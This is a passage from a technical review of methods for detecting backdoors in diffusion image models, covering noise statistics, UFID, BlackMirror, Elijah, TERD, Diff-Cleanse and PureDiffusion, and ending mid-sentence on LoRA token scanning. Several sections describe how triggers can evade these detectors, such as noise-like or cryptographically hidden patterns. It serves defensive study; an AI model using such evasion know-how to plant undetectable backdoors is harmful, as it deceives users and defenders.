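DisDet uses only one of many ways to check whether numbers are Gaussian, and much simpler statistics would be more sensitive to some triggers. For example, the average of 3,072 clean values has a standard deviation of 0.018. A uniform shift of 0.1 at full noise strength would move that average by more than five standard deviations but hardly affect the DisDet score.

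The sum of the squared values is another candidate. For clean noise on CIFAR-10, it follows the chi-squared distribution, with a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 78. For the blended trigger in the calculation above, it would average about 1,137, far lower than any clean array would produce. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) compares the sums of squares from a collection of arrays with the chi-squared distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed and expected share of values below any given level. But an array can have a normal sum of squares without being clean. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) similarly notes that a normal sum of squares does not guarantee a plausible image, and instead applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the values of single arrays.

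None of these statistics depends on position either. Hwang and colleagues address this with the Fourier transform, which splits an array into waves of different frequencies. In independent Gaussian noise, the energy is spread evenly over the frequencies, apart from random variation. In the array that fades from dark to light, most of the energy would be in the lowest frequencies. In their experiments with the image model FLUX, noise with the right histogram but the wrong spectrum produced visibly worse pictures.

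Another option is Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbouring values are. *Go-with-the-Flow* (2025), a paper on video generation, combines it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check that noise is still Gaussian after being warped to follow the motion in a video.

The closest precedent is watermark detection. The Tree-Ring scheme marks images by writing a pattern of rings into the Fourier transform of the initial noise. *METR* (2024), which presents another watermarking method, explains that such a mark can be found by estimating the initial noise from the finished image and testing whether its Fourier transform deviates from a normal distribution. A defender could look for a trigger in the same way, even without having seen the original noise. But the estimate requires running the denoising process backwards, which a customer without the model cannot do directly, and estimation errors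 could be mistaken for a trigger.

No one seems to have applied these richer tests to backdoor triggers in the input noise, so it is unclear how much they would add. They should be good at detecting triggers that are pictures, such as Hello Kitty, because these have large areas of similar brightness. A trigger that looks like random noise has no such areas, so a check for smooth patterns would probably miss it. *TERD* does use position when it compares two noise distributions, but the defender first has to recover the trigger from the model.

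### Comparing many arrays

A fixed trigger stays the same each time someone uses it, while random noise varies. A defender who keeps the arrays that users submit can therefore look for a repeated pattern without knowing what the trigger looks like.

A trigger made of pure black and white pixels, blended at γ = 0.6, shifts each of the 3,072 values in the input noise up or down by 0.4. A defender can test for it by multiplying two input arrays position by position and adding up the products. For two clean arrays, the sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 55. If both arrays carry the trigger, the shared pattern adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 at every position, or about 492 in total, which is almost nine standard deviations. In principle, the defender could find this trigger the second time anyone used it. Resubmitting a saved array would also cause a match, but exact copies are easy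 to recognise.

Weaker triggers need more data because the sum depends on the square of the shift. At half the strength, the sum would be about 123, a little over two standard deviations, and a company comparing thousands of arrays would often see sums of that size. Averaging over many triggered arrays helps because the random parts cancel out and the fixed part remains. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) describes how attackers use averages in this way to estimate a watermark from finished images, with more images giving a better estimate. A defender looking for a trigger has a harder task because nobody has sorted the inputs into triggered and clean ones.

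Watermarks also show that comparing arrays can reveal patterns that are invisible in any one of them. In a scheme called Gaussian Shading, a secret key determines the sign of each noise value, and the sizes of the values are random. Without the key, a single array is indistinguishable from clean noise. But all arrays with the same key have the same signs, so the product of the values at the same position in two arrays averages 0.64 instead of zero.

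Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, tested whether a neural network could learn to detect such patterns in finished images. For each of several watermarking schemes, they trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. Accuracy on new images was 100% for every scheme except the paper's own, where it stayed at 50%. The schemes detected included Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading.

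Their scheme chooses the signs with a pseudorandom code, a cryptographic construction that produces a new pattern for every image. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test without the key can distinguish the resulting arrays from clean noise, no matter how many it compares. The experiments used smaller parameters than the proof requires, and Gunn and colleagues advise against relying on their implementation where undetectability is critical. The watermark result also doesn't settle whether a backdoor trigger can be hidden this way, because a separate program with the key reads the watermark, while a backdoored diffusion model would have to detect the pattern on its own.

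## Do the generated images give a trigger away?

Any defender can inspect the generated images, even a customer who has no access to the noise. But one image is rarely enough to identify a backdoor. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach and the image shows a cat, the model may have a backdoor or may have made a mistake. Image-based detectors therefore generate several images from slightly different inputs and look for something that stays the same when it should vary. UFID measures how similar the whole images are, while BlackMirror looks for a single mismatch with the prompt that recurs across them.

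### Comparing whole pictures

Guan and colleagues designed UFID as a filter for a model already in use. It handles each incoming input in five steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the input, four by default. To a noise array, UFID adds fresh Gaussian noise at a hundredth of full strength. To a prompt, it appends an unrelated phrase chosen at random, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
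2. Generate one image from the original input and one from each copy.
3. Turn each image into a vector with an encoder, by default a version of CLIP.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. Average the similarities over all pairs, and flag the input if the average exceeds a threshold.

The prompt "a boat on a lake" and three altered copies give four images, which form six pairs. In a clean model, the pairs' similarities might range from 0.69 to 0.74, with an average of 0.72. If the prompt contains a trigger for a fixed image, they might range from 0.92 to 0.96, with an average of 0.94. A threshold of 0.80 separates these two cases. But if the trigger only replaces the boat with a swan, the lake, the light and the appended phrases still vary. The average might then be 0.74, which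 is below the threshold, so UFID would not flag the prompt.

(The published formula divides the sum of the similarities by n(n − 1) for n images, which gives half the average. This makes no difference as long as the threshold is on the same scale.)

Guan and colleagues set the threshold by generating images from 20 clean inputs, computing each image's average similarity to the other 19, and taking the highest average. The 20 inputs are unrelated, but the test compares images from variants of one input. Four pictures of a boat on a lake usually resemble each other more than pictures of a lake, a violin and a street market do. When the inputs are prompts, the threshold may therefore be too low, which would cause false alarms.

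### Why triggered images should look alike

Guan and colleagues justify the method with a causal argument. In a clean model, the input causes the image, so changing the input changes the image. A backdoor introduces a confounder, or common cause, because the attack both puts the trigger into the input and trains the model to associate the trigger with the target. Adding a little noise leaves the trigger intact, so the altered input is effectively the same trigger on a new draw of noise, and the model generates the target again.

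The claim about triggered inputs is plausible, but the claim about clean ones needs qualifying. Adding noise at a hundredth of full strength raises the variance of a clean array only from 1 to 1.0001, and DDIM would normally produce similar pictures from the original and perturbed arrays. Guan and colleagues ran their noise tests on models whose usual sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so clean images differ even if the defender changes nothing. Much of the variety in a clean batch may therefore come from the sampler rather than the perturbation. A defender using DDIM would probably need a larger perturbation.

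They also offer a theorem. Let σ_c be the variance of the images from clean noise, σ_b the variance of the images from triggered noise, and ρ² the variance of the clean input after the defender has added noise. The theorem rests on three premises:

- clean and triggered images both follow Gaussian distributions;
- multiplying the variance of the input noise by ρ² divides the variance of the images by ρ² (a lemma that they derive for idealised models);
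- σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ².

After the perturbation, the variances are σ_c/ρ² and σ_b/ρ², and their difference is at least ρ²/ρ² = 1. As a corollary, two clean images are on average further apart than two triggered ones.

The third premise already assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones. The theorem only shows that some of this gap remains after the perturbation, which makes it smaller. With σ_c = 5, σ_b = 1 and ρ² = 2, the variances fall to 2.5 and 0.5, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. If the lemma described real models, a defender would do better to leave the inputs unperturbed and compare images from repeated runs.

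The premises also fit real images badly. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 1. The proof sets ρ² to 2, which makes the assumed gap impossible on that scale. Under the Gaussian premise, every picture is one average image plus independent random variation at each pixel, which describes static better than photographs. Setting ρ² to 2 also corresponds to adding noise at full strength, a hundred times stronger than the noise UFID adds. The theorem doesn't cover appended phrases. The case for UFID therefore rests on its experiments.

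### How well similarity works

UFID worked well on models without prompts. Guan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 clean noise arrays and matching triggered ones, with the TrojDiff and BadDiffusion attacks. The average AUC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CelebA. The method also worked when the target was a class of images. When TrojDiff's target on CIFAR-10 was any horse, the AUC was 0.98, presumably because two horses still look more alike than two random CIFAR-10 pictures. The scores on CIFAR-10 were almost perfectly separable, but the chosen threshold still misclassified some arrays. Precision averaged 0.93 and recall 0.94, which implies that UFID flagged about 7% of clean arrays.

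For text-to-image models, Guan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from two specialised collections, one of celebrity portraits and one of Pokémon pictures. The AUC averaged 0.89, ranging from 0.81 to 0.82 for the personalisation attack up to 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion. Precision and recall on the portraits averaged 0.85 and 0.84, so roughly 15% of clean prompts caused a false alarm.

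The choice of encoder mattered a great deal. Against VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon captions, the AUC was 0.94 with the default CLIP encoder and 0.64 with a similar-sized network trained to classify photographs. Guan and colleagues also tried SSIM, which compares the pixels of two images directly and needs no encoder. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 1.00 when TrojDiff's target was a single image but only 0.84 when the target was any horse, because two pictures of horses share a subject without matching pixel by pixel.

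Other groups have since tested UFID on ordinary prompts and a wider range of attacks, with much worse results. The table gives its AUC in three sets of tests.

| Attack | Tests by Guan and colleagues | Tests in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | Tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.94–0.96 | 0.999 | not tested |
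| Rickrolling | 0.87–0.91 | 0.374 | 0.617 |
| Personalisation | 0.81–0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| BadT2I | not reported for plain UFID | 0.287 | 0.714 |
| EvilEdit | not tested | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| IBA | not tested | 0.137 | not tested |

The September 2026 tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* also included two newer attacks. UFID's AUC was 0.68 against MasqLoRA, which hides its backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and 0.52 against STEBA, which injects backdoors with less computation. Its AUC against Rickrolling fell to 0.40 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

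An AUC below 0.5 means the test does worse than chance, because triggered prompts usually score as less similar than clean ones. For IBA, the clean prompt scores higher in 86% of pairs. A defender could reverse the test for IBA, but the reversed test would miss VillanDiffusion, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. IBA's triggered prompts may score low because an appended phrase can disrupt the sentence-structure trigger. The batch would then contain both target images and ordinary ones, so it would look varied.

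The results for Rickrolling are harder to explain. Its trigger still works when the phrase is appended, yet UFID's AUC ranges from 0.37 to 0.91 in the table. The groups used different prompts and targets, and none of these tests shows which difference mattered.

*BlackMirror* gives the average similarity scores behind such results, measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack and effect | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
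|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling, swapped object | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling, added style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| BadT2I, inserted patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, added style | 0.748 | 0.764 |
| BadT2I, swapped object | 0.748 | 0.757 |

VillanDiffusion and the object version of Rickrolling leave a gap of about 0.13, which is easy to detect. In the other four cases the gap is at most 0.02. A difference that small can easily disappear or reverse with other prompts, which may be why the results for BadT2I fall on both sides of 0.5.

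### Targets that vary

Guan and colleagues warn that UFID will be limited when triggered images are as diverse as clean ones, and they name BadT2I as an example. To address this, they add a second score that measures the mismatch between the prompt and the picture. The score is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the two, with the sign reversed. If the prompt is for a motorbike and the picture shows a bicycle, the similarity should be low and the score high.

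With this addition, the AUC against BadT2I was 0.94 for swapped objects, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles, on 100 prompts for each. Those figures are hard to reconcile with later measurements of the same signal. *BlackMirror* reports an average similarity between prompt and image of 0.3206 for clean prompts. For BadT2I it is 0.3046 with a swapped object, 0.3190 with a style and 0.3203 with a patch, so the patch makes almost no difference. The two papers used different prompts and possibly different patches, so UFID's improvement may depend on the examples.

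Guan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and ties the trigger to a mixture of the target image and ordinary images, so that triggered outputs look more varied. UFID's performance fell gradually as the share of ordinary images rose. But the average squared difference between the outputs and the target image soon exceeded 0.15, at which point the outputs no longer resembled the target and Guan and colleagues counted the backdoor as a failure.

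This is reassuring only for the type of attack tested, TrojDiff with one fixed image as its target. An attacker who wants to swap one object gets varied pictures without any mixing, and so faces no trade-off. The average difference is also a crude measure of failure. If half the outputs matched the target exactly and half were unrelated, the average would be large, although the backdoor would still work half the time.

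### Looking for one mismatch

BlackMirror is based on the observation that a trigger may fix one part of the picture while leaving most of it free to vary. UFID measures how much the images vary overall, whereas BlackMirror estimates how often a particular feature appears in them. It treats a feature as suspicious if it almost always appears without being requested in the prompt.

For swapped objects, *BlackMirror* describes two stages. The first finds mismatches:

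1. A language model lists the visible objects that the prompt mentions.
2. A vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it in text, lists the objects in the generated picture. It does this five times, and the method keeps only objects that appear in at least three of the lists.
3. The language model matches the two lists, treating synonyms as the same object. Objects on both lists are safe. Objects only in the picture are "new", and objects only in the prompt are "lost".

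The second stage checks whether the mismatches persist:

4. The method removes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random and generates a new image. It does this five times.
5. For each new or lost object, it asks the vision-language model whether each of the five images contains the object.
6. It averages the answers and flags the prompt if any object's average exceeds 0.999.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog sits under an umbrella on the beach", with an invisible character as the trigger, and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella, a beach and a boat. The umbrella and the beach are safe, the cat and the boat are new, and the dog is lost. The altered prompts might be "a dog sits on the beach" and "a dog sits under an umbrella", still with the invisible character. If all five new pictures show a cat and no dog, both mismatches persist. If only two show a boat, the boat probably appeared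 by chance.

The answers in step 5 are probabilities. Before a vision-language model replies, it gives the words "yes" and "no" raw scores, and BlackMirror converts these into

p(yes) = exp(score of yes) / (exp(score of yes) + exp(score of no))

For a lost object, it uses 1 − p(yes). The raw scores come from the defender's own vision-language model, so the method still needs only images from the suspect model. The threshold is so strict that, in practice, BlackMirror flags an object only when its score is almost exactly 1 in all five images. If the vision-language model gives the cat a probability of 1 in four images and 0.99 in the fifth, the average is 0.998 and the cat doesn't count.

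BlackMirror also checks the same five images for regions that look pasted in and for an artistic style that the prompt didn't mention. In these two checks, "yes" only has to score higher than "no". BlackMirror flags the prompt if any of the three checks finds something persistent.

### Why persistence matters

Without the second stage, BlackMirror's average false positive rate rises from 15.09% to 93.06%, and in seven of the eight tests it flags every clean prompt. This happens because prompts are short and pictures are full of detail. A prompt for a dog on a beach also produces sky, sand, waves and perhaps a boat. The model may also leave out something small that the prompt mentioned. On average, about three mismatches per prompt remain after the first stage, so almost any picture looks suspicious if one mismatch is enough.

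If an unrequested object appears in half of a clean model's pictures, the chance that it appears in all five new ones is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an object that appears 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. Repetition therefore filters out objects that appear by accident, but not those the model usually adds. If a clean model nearly always gives a bride a bouquet, the bouquet is as persistent as a backdoor's target. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of mismatches, because one persistent mismatch is enough for an alarm. If each of three innocent mismatches independently had a 5% chance of persisting, the prompt would have a 14% chance of a false alarm.

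The experimental results are consistent with this. When the number of new images rose from one to five, the false positive rate fell from 25% to 14% for BadT2I with a swapped object and from 56% to 28% for VillanDiffusion, but stayed at 20% for the style version of Rickrolling. According to *BlackMirror*, the gains level off beyond five images, as expected if the remaining false alarms come from consistent tendencies of the image model or the vision-language model.

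Likewise, if a backdoor's target had an independent 80% chance of appearing in each triggered picture, it would appear in all five new ones only 33% of the time. BlackMirror can still catch a backdoor with that success rate if the original object is missing from all five, or if success depends mostly on the prompt, so that a trigger that works once with a given prompt tends to work again.

### BlackMirror against the other detectors

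*BlackMirror* compares methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using eight combinations of attack and effect. Besides UFID, the comparison includes a simple black-box test based on the CLIP similarity between prompt and image, and three white-box methods. Each cell below gives F1 and then the false positive rate, both in percent. A dash means GrainPS was not part of that test.

| Attack and effect | BlackMirror | UFID | CLIP | GrainPS (white-box) | NaviT2I (white-box) | T2IShield (white-box) |
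|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 87.0 / 14.3 | 66.7 / 52.0 | 56.0 / 44.0 | – | 87.0 / 4.0 | 44.0 / 26.7 |
| EvilEdit, object | 85.7 / 10.3 | 60.9 / 37.9 | 73.7 / 50.0 | 86.9 / 17.3 | 68.9 / 18.0 | 42.9 / 73.3 |
| Personalisation, object | 97.8 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 51.9 | 82.8 / 28.0 | 88.4 / 8.6 | 92.0 / 8.2 | 69.7 / 66.7 |
| Rickrolling, object | 98.0 / 4.0 | 94.6 / 60.0 | 82.8 / 36.0 | 96.7 / 0.9 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 69.7 / 53.3 |
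| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 80.0 / 28.1 | 90.9 / 0.0 | 75.8 / 64.0 | 93.1 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 14.0 | 88.6 / 26.7 |
| BadT2I, patch | 90.6 / 16.0 | 68.9 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | – | 92.9 / 6.0 | 22.2 / 35.7 |
| Rickrolling, style | 90.9 / 20.0 | 62.5 / 68.4 | 65.3 / 32.0 | – | 88.7 / 8.0 | 35.6 / 48.0 |
| BadT2I, style | 85.7 / 28.0 | 71.0 / 60.0 | 38.1 / 36.0 | – | 88.4 / 6.0 | 5.9 / 32.0 |
| Average | 89.46 / 15.09 | 72.29 / 48.78 | 65.55 / 42.50 | 91.29 / 8.10 | 87.14 / 9.27 | 47.31 / 45.30 |

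BlackMirror beats UFID on everything except the fixed image, and its average recall is 95% against UFID's 80%. It also comes close to the white-box methods. GrainPS has the highest average F1, but that average covers only four attacks, on which BlackMirror averages 90.4. The white-box methods have a clearer advantage in false alarms, with GrainPS and NaviT2I both averaging below 10%. The paper's discussion gives BlackMirror's false positive rates for swapped objects as below 5%, but its results list 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. A false positive rate of 15% is high for a service whose prompts are almost all clean.

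Asking a vision-language model directly about a backdoor does not work nearly as well. Qwen2.5-VL, the model that BlackMirror uses, had an average F1 of 69 on its own. BlackMirror improves on UFID while taking only slightly longer, 25.5 seconds per prompt compared with 24.0, because both spend most of their time generating images.

In a repeat of the comparison that used other targets, BlackMirror had a similar average F1 of 88.5 and a false positive rate of 11%. UFID's average F1 fell to 58.7, with a false positive rate of 59%. UFID also lost its lead on attacks that produce a fixed image. Against VillanDiffusion with a different target picture, its F1 was 73.9, compared with 94.1 for BlackMirror. UFID's advantage on such attacks may therefore depend on the picture or on how well the threshold happens to fit.

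The percentages for individual tests are less precise than they look. *BlackMirror* describes 200 prompts per target, half of them with triggers, but its results are consistent with tests on only 50. For EvilEdit, a false positive rate of 10.34% is 3 out of 29, and a recall of 85.71% is 18 out of 21. With only 29 clean cases, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 26%. The average over all eight tests is more reliable.

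The labelling method also explains the uneven split into 29 and 21. A trigger does not always work, so a vision-language model checked each image for the target. If it found none, the example counted as clean even though the prompt contained the trigger. Recall here is therefore the share of successful triggers that a detector flags. This labelling could favour BlackMirror, which uses the same kind of model to find the target. If both models miss a small cat, for example, BlackMirror's failure to flag the backdoor counts as a correct decision.

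The threshold may also make the results look better, because the default of 0.999 was the best compromise in a trial on the same attacks. For BadT2I with a swapped object, a threshold of 0.5 gave a false positive rate of 50%, and a threshold of 0.9999 cut recall to 50%. Recall also rose from 84% to 90% as the threshold tightened from 0.99 to 0.999, which is impossible if the images and labels stay the same. The two figures probably come from separate runs, so the six-point difference gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

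BlackMirror appears to be the newest black-box detector for text-to-image models, but independent tests of it seem to be lacking. In February 2026, *Backdoor Sentinel* still listed UFID as the only known detector of this kind, and UFID was also the only black-box method in the September comparison in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*.

### When BlackMirror has nothing to find

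BlackMirror depends on a mismatch that someone can see and name. In the repeated comparison, its recall was 52% when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bicycles and 90% when it turned dogs into cats. This is probably because the language model is instructed to treat two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other or if they look alike in most images. These instructions prevent false alarms over "puppy" and "dog", but they also make swaps between similar objects easier to miss.

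The defender must also know what kinds of effect to look for. BlackMirror has separate checks for objects, patches and styles, and it detects fixed images only through the objects they contain or lack. A trigger could instead change something the prompt leaves open, such as a person's apparent age or a car's brand. The image would then show everything the prompt asked for, and a list of its objects might look normal.

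Detection also depends on the vision-language model. If the model fails to recognise the target in even one of the five new pictures, the average can fall below 0.999. If it reports a pasted region where there is none, it causes a false alarm. *BlackMirror* lists this dependence as a limitation and says detection should improve as such models do. Better recognition would help with small or unusual objects, but it would not make a clean model's tendencies less persistent.

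Finally, the trigger has to survive the changes to the prompt. Removing "umbrella" leaves an invisible character or a phrase like "beautiful cat" in place, and all the triggers in BlackMirror's tests were characters, words or short phrases. A trigger that depends on a sentence's word order or overall meaning is more fragile, because deleting objects from the sentence could switch the backdoor off in the new images. The mismatch would then disappear, just as an innocent one does.

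## Can a whole model be screened before any trigger is known?

Generating a batch of ordinary images rarely reveals a backdoor, because random inputs almost never contain the trigger. Most model-level methods therefore use trigger recovery. They search for a pattern, then decide whether it is evidence of a backdoor. The second step is necessary because the search returns a pattern for every model, including clean ones.

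### Elijah: half a trigger in the first prediction

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to detect and remove backdoors in diffusion models. The method exploits how noise triggers work. During training, the attacker's noising process adds a little of the trigger at every step, so the network learns to remove a little at every denoising step. Given triggered noise, the network's prediction should therefore contain a fraction of the trigger.

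Elijah searches for a pattern τ that minimises

‖average of ε̂(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

The average is over many draws of clean noise ε, T is the first denoising step, and λ is the fraction of the trigger that the prediction should contain. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so if a candidate pattern has the value 0.8 at some pixel and the average prediction there is 0.4, that pixel fits perfectly. A clean network should treat nearly everything at the noisiest step as noise, so its average prediction would be closer to 0.8 and the fit would be poor.

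The search uses only the first step because the defender knows that the network's input there is Gaussian noise plus the pattern. Inputs to later steps depend on earlier predictions, so including those steps takes much more computation.

The defender then generates a batch of images from noise with the recovered pattern and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noisy images. Low values of both suggest a backdoor, because the model keeps producing the same clear image. A pattern recovered from a clean model usually produces poor images.

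Screening a model before any trigger is known requires white-box access and some clean models for comparison. If the defender also has models backdoored with a different attack, they can train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Otherwise, they set thresholds so that a chosen share of the clean models, such as 5%, would fail. An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. When both clean and backdoored models were available for reference, accuracy was 98% to 100% for every attack.

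Other groups had less success with Elijah. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found it 100% accurate against BadDiffusion, but only 62% and 50% accurate for two of the four kinds of model they attacked with VillanDiffusion. In *TERD*'s tests, Elijah flagged every model backdoored with TrojDiff, but also every clean model.

### TERD: cancelling what the defender doesn't know

The fraction λ depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. *TERD* describes a way to avoid guessing it. In a backdoored model, the prediction for triggered noise differs from the true noise by some multiple of the trigger. The multiple is the same for any two draws of noise at the same step, so it disappears when the defender subtracts one error from the other. TERD searches for a pattern r that minimises

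‖[ε̂(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [ε̂(x₂, t) − ε₂]‖ − λ‖r‖

Here x₁ and x₂ are two noisy arrays containing the pattern, ε₁ and ε₂ are their noise, and λ is now a small weight. The last term rewards larger patterns so that the search doesn't settle on an empty one.

To build x₁ and x₂, the defender would also need the target image, which is unknown. But the image has almost no influence at the noisiest steps, so TERD starts there and uses random noise in place of the image. A theorem in the paper supports this substitution by showing that the KL divergence between arrays made from the real target and those made from random noise never increases as noising continues. Once TERD has a rough pattern, it generates an image from it in ten DDIM steps and uses that image to refine the pattern. Without this refinement, only a third of clean models passed the test.

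TERD tests the pattern rather than the images, because TrojDiff's targets can vary. It computes the KL divergence between the recovered noise distribution and N(0, I) at each position, then takes the mean and variance over all positions. The variance helps distinguish small patches from faint uniform patterns. If the attacker adds a patch of value 1 to full-strength noise, each patch position contributes ½ · 1² = 0.5. For a patch covering 1% of the array, the mean is only 0.005, the same as for a uniform pattern of value 0.1. But the variance is about 0.0025 for the patch and zero for the uniform pattern.

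TERD needs the model's weights because its search follows gradients through the network. It also needs reference models, either 5 clean and 50 backdoored ones to train a small classifier, or 100 clean ones. With clean models only, it flags a model whose mean or variance exceeds the clean average by more than three standard deviations. Both versions classified every model correctly in the main tests on CIFAR-10. The same classifier and thresholds also made no errors on models that generate larger pictures of faces, which is useful because training 100 large reference models would take a lot of computation. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train a model.

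### Diff-Cleanse: ruling out natural triggers

Jiang and colleagues search for a pattern that makes a batch of generated images as similar as possible, as measured by an image encoder. Similarity alone is not enough to identify a backdoor, because clean models also have patterns that reduce the variety of their output. These "natural" triggers tend to produce pure black images or random noise, while an attacker presumably wants a recognisable picture. The researchers therefore penalise images whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are, is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, average accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

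The method then measures the share of generated images that form a cluster of near-duplicates, meaning that their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. It flags the model if the share is at least 0.5. If 11 of 16 images show the same pink hat, the share is 0.69 and the method flags the model.

Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models and report accuracy of 97% to 100% for each type. The method also detected backdoors whose target is a class of images, even though the recovered triggers produced the right class in only 71% to 73% of images.

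The search assumes white-box access, although the paper calls it "Black Box Trigger Inversion". The name may refer to the search's method of estimating gradients, which uses the formula for the noising process.

Diff-Cleanse needs no reference models because its thresholds are fixed. Jiang and colleagues chose those thresholds "based on empirical observations" of particular models. A clean model trained on a narrow subject, such as passport photographs, might produce images similar enough to one another to be flagged without any trigger.

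### PureDiffusion: more steps and two verdicts

PureDiffusion, the method in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), extends Elijah's search from one denoising step to the first 50. For this, the defender needs to know what fraction of the trigger the network removes at each step. For BadDiffusion, the paper's formula simplifies to

λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

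At the first denoising step, ᾱₜ is nearly 0 and αₜ is slightly below 1, so the fraction is just over 0.5, which explains why Elijah's value works for this attack. The fraction shrinks as the image becomes clearer. *TERD* and PureDiffusion disagree about TrojDiff. *TERD* gives the trigger's share of the prediction as zero, while PureDiffusion's derivation gives a positive share.

After this search, PureDiffusion refines the pattern by comparing predictions for two draws of noise, much as TERD does. The combined search takes about 40 seconds. The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger exactly, and in nearly half the scenarios tested, it produced the target more reliably than that trigger did.

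PureDiffusion flags a model if either of two tests is positive:

- Images generated with the pattern are at least five times less diverse than images generated without it. If the average distance between images falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the ratio is 6 and the model fails.
- The KL divergence between the pattern's distribution and Gaussian noise exceeds a threshold set from clean models.

The two tests have different weaknesses. The diversity test can miss a trigger that produces three different pictures equally often, because two thirds of image pairs do not match and the average distance stays high. In an experiment with three targets, the diversity test detected 52% of backdoored models and the KL test 97%. With triggers designed to resemble Gaussian noise, the diversity test detected 97% and the KL test only 24%. Used together, they detected at least 97% in both experiments.

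The paper also describes a "gray-box" version for defenders who can't read the weights. But to estimate the fractions λₜ, the defender plants another backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, and the search still sends gradients back through the network. Both steps need the weights, so in practice all four methods require the model file.

| Method | Access assumed or needed | Reference models | Evidence of a backdoor |
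|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | White-box | Clean models, and optionally models backdoored with another attack | Similar, smooth images |
| TERD | White-box | 5 clean and 50 backdoored, or 100 clean | A pattern far from Gaussian noise |
| Diff-Cleanse | White-box | None | At least half the images nearly identical |
| PureDiffusion | White-box, including the version called gray-box | Clean models for the KL test | Fivefold loss of diversity, or a pattern far from Gaussian noise |

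### When the search fails

A recovery-based test passes a backdoored model if its search misses the trigger, because the images then look as varied as usual and the pattern it finds looks harmless. The comparison in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* shows how often this can happen. It covers 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. The default triggers come with the attacks, such as a white box or a small stop sign. The difficult triggers include warning signs and a larger stop sign. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

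| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89 / 53 | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25 / 50 | 12 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, default | 43 / 13 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16 / 17 | 65 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12 / 40 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8 / 32 | 6 / 14 | 76 / 4 |

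TERD's recall against BadDiffusion falls from 96% to 12% when only the trigger image changes. With the larger stop sign as the trigger on one type of model, the patterns recovered by Elijah and TERD never produced the target, while PureDiffusion's did so 69% of the time. A clean result from TERD is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, but a detection is much more informative.

The papers also disagree about how the share of poisoned training data affects detection. *TERD* reports perfect results with as little as 2% of the data poisoned. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* finds that TERD struggles to recover a small stop-sign trigger at around 10%. Each paper tested its own method on triggers it chose, so PureDiffusion's lead may also shrink when others test it.

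Attackers can try to defeat the search. An and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained the model against Elijah's removal procedure, but that training failed to implant the backdoor. In *TERD*, shrinking the trigger to a tenth of its strength weakened detection for TrojDiff but visibly damaged the model's ordinary images. These results don't rule out better attacks, and a 2026 study reports a noise backdoor that three recovery-based defences never detected.

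### Scanning the vocabulary of a LoRA adapter

Triggers in the prompt are harder to search for with gradients than triggers in the noise, because a prompt consists of separate tokens, while noise values can change gradually. But CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, has a vocabulary of only about 49,000 tokens, so a defender can try every token if each trial takes little enough compute.

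Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TOKENSCANNER*, do this for LoRA adapters, without generating any images. Their method relies on a side effect of training. Each time the trigger appears in a training prompt, it pushes the adapter's weights in a direction determined by the trigger's embedding. The context varies from prompt to prompt, so its effects partly cancel out, while the trigger's effects accumulate. The adapter's change to a weight matrix is then approximately

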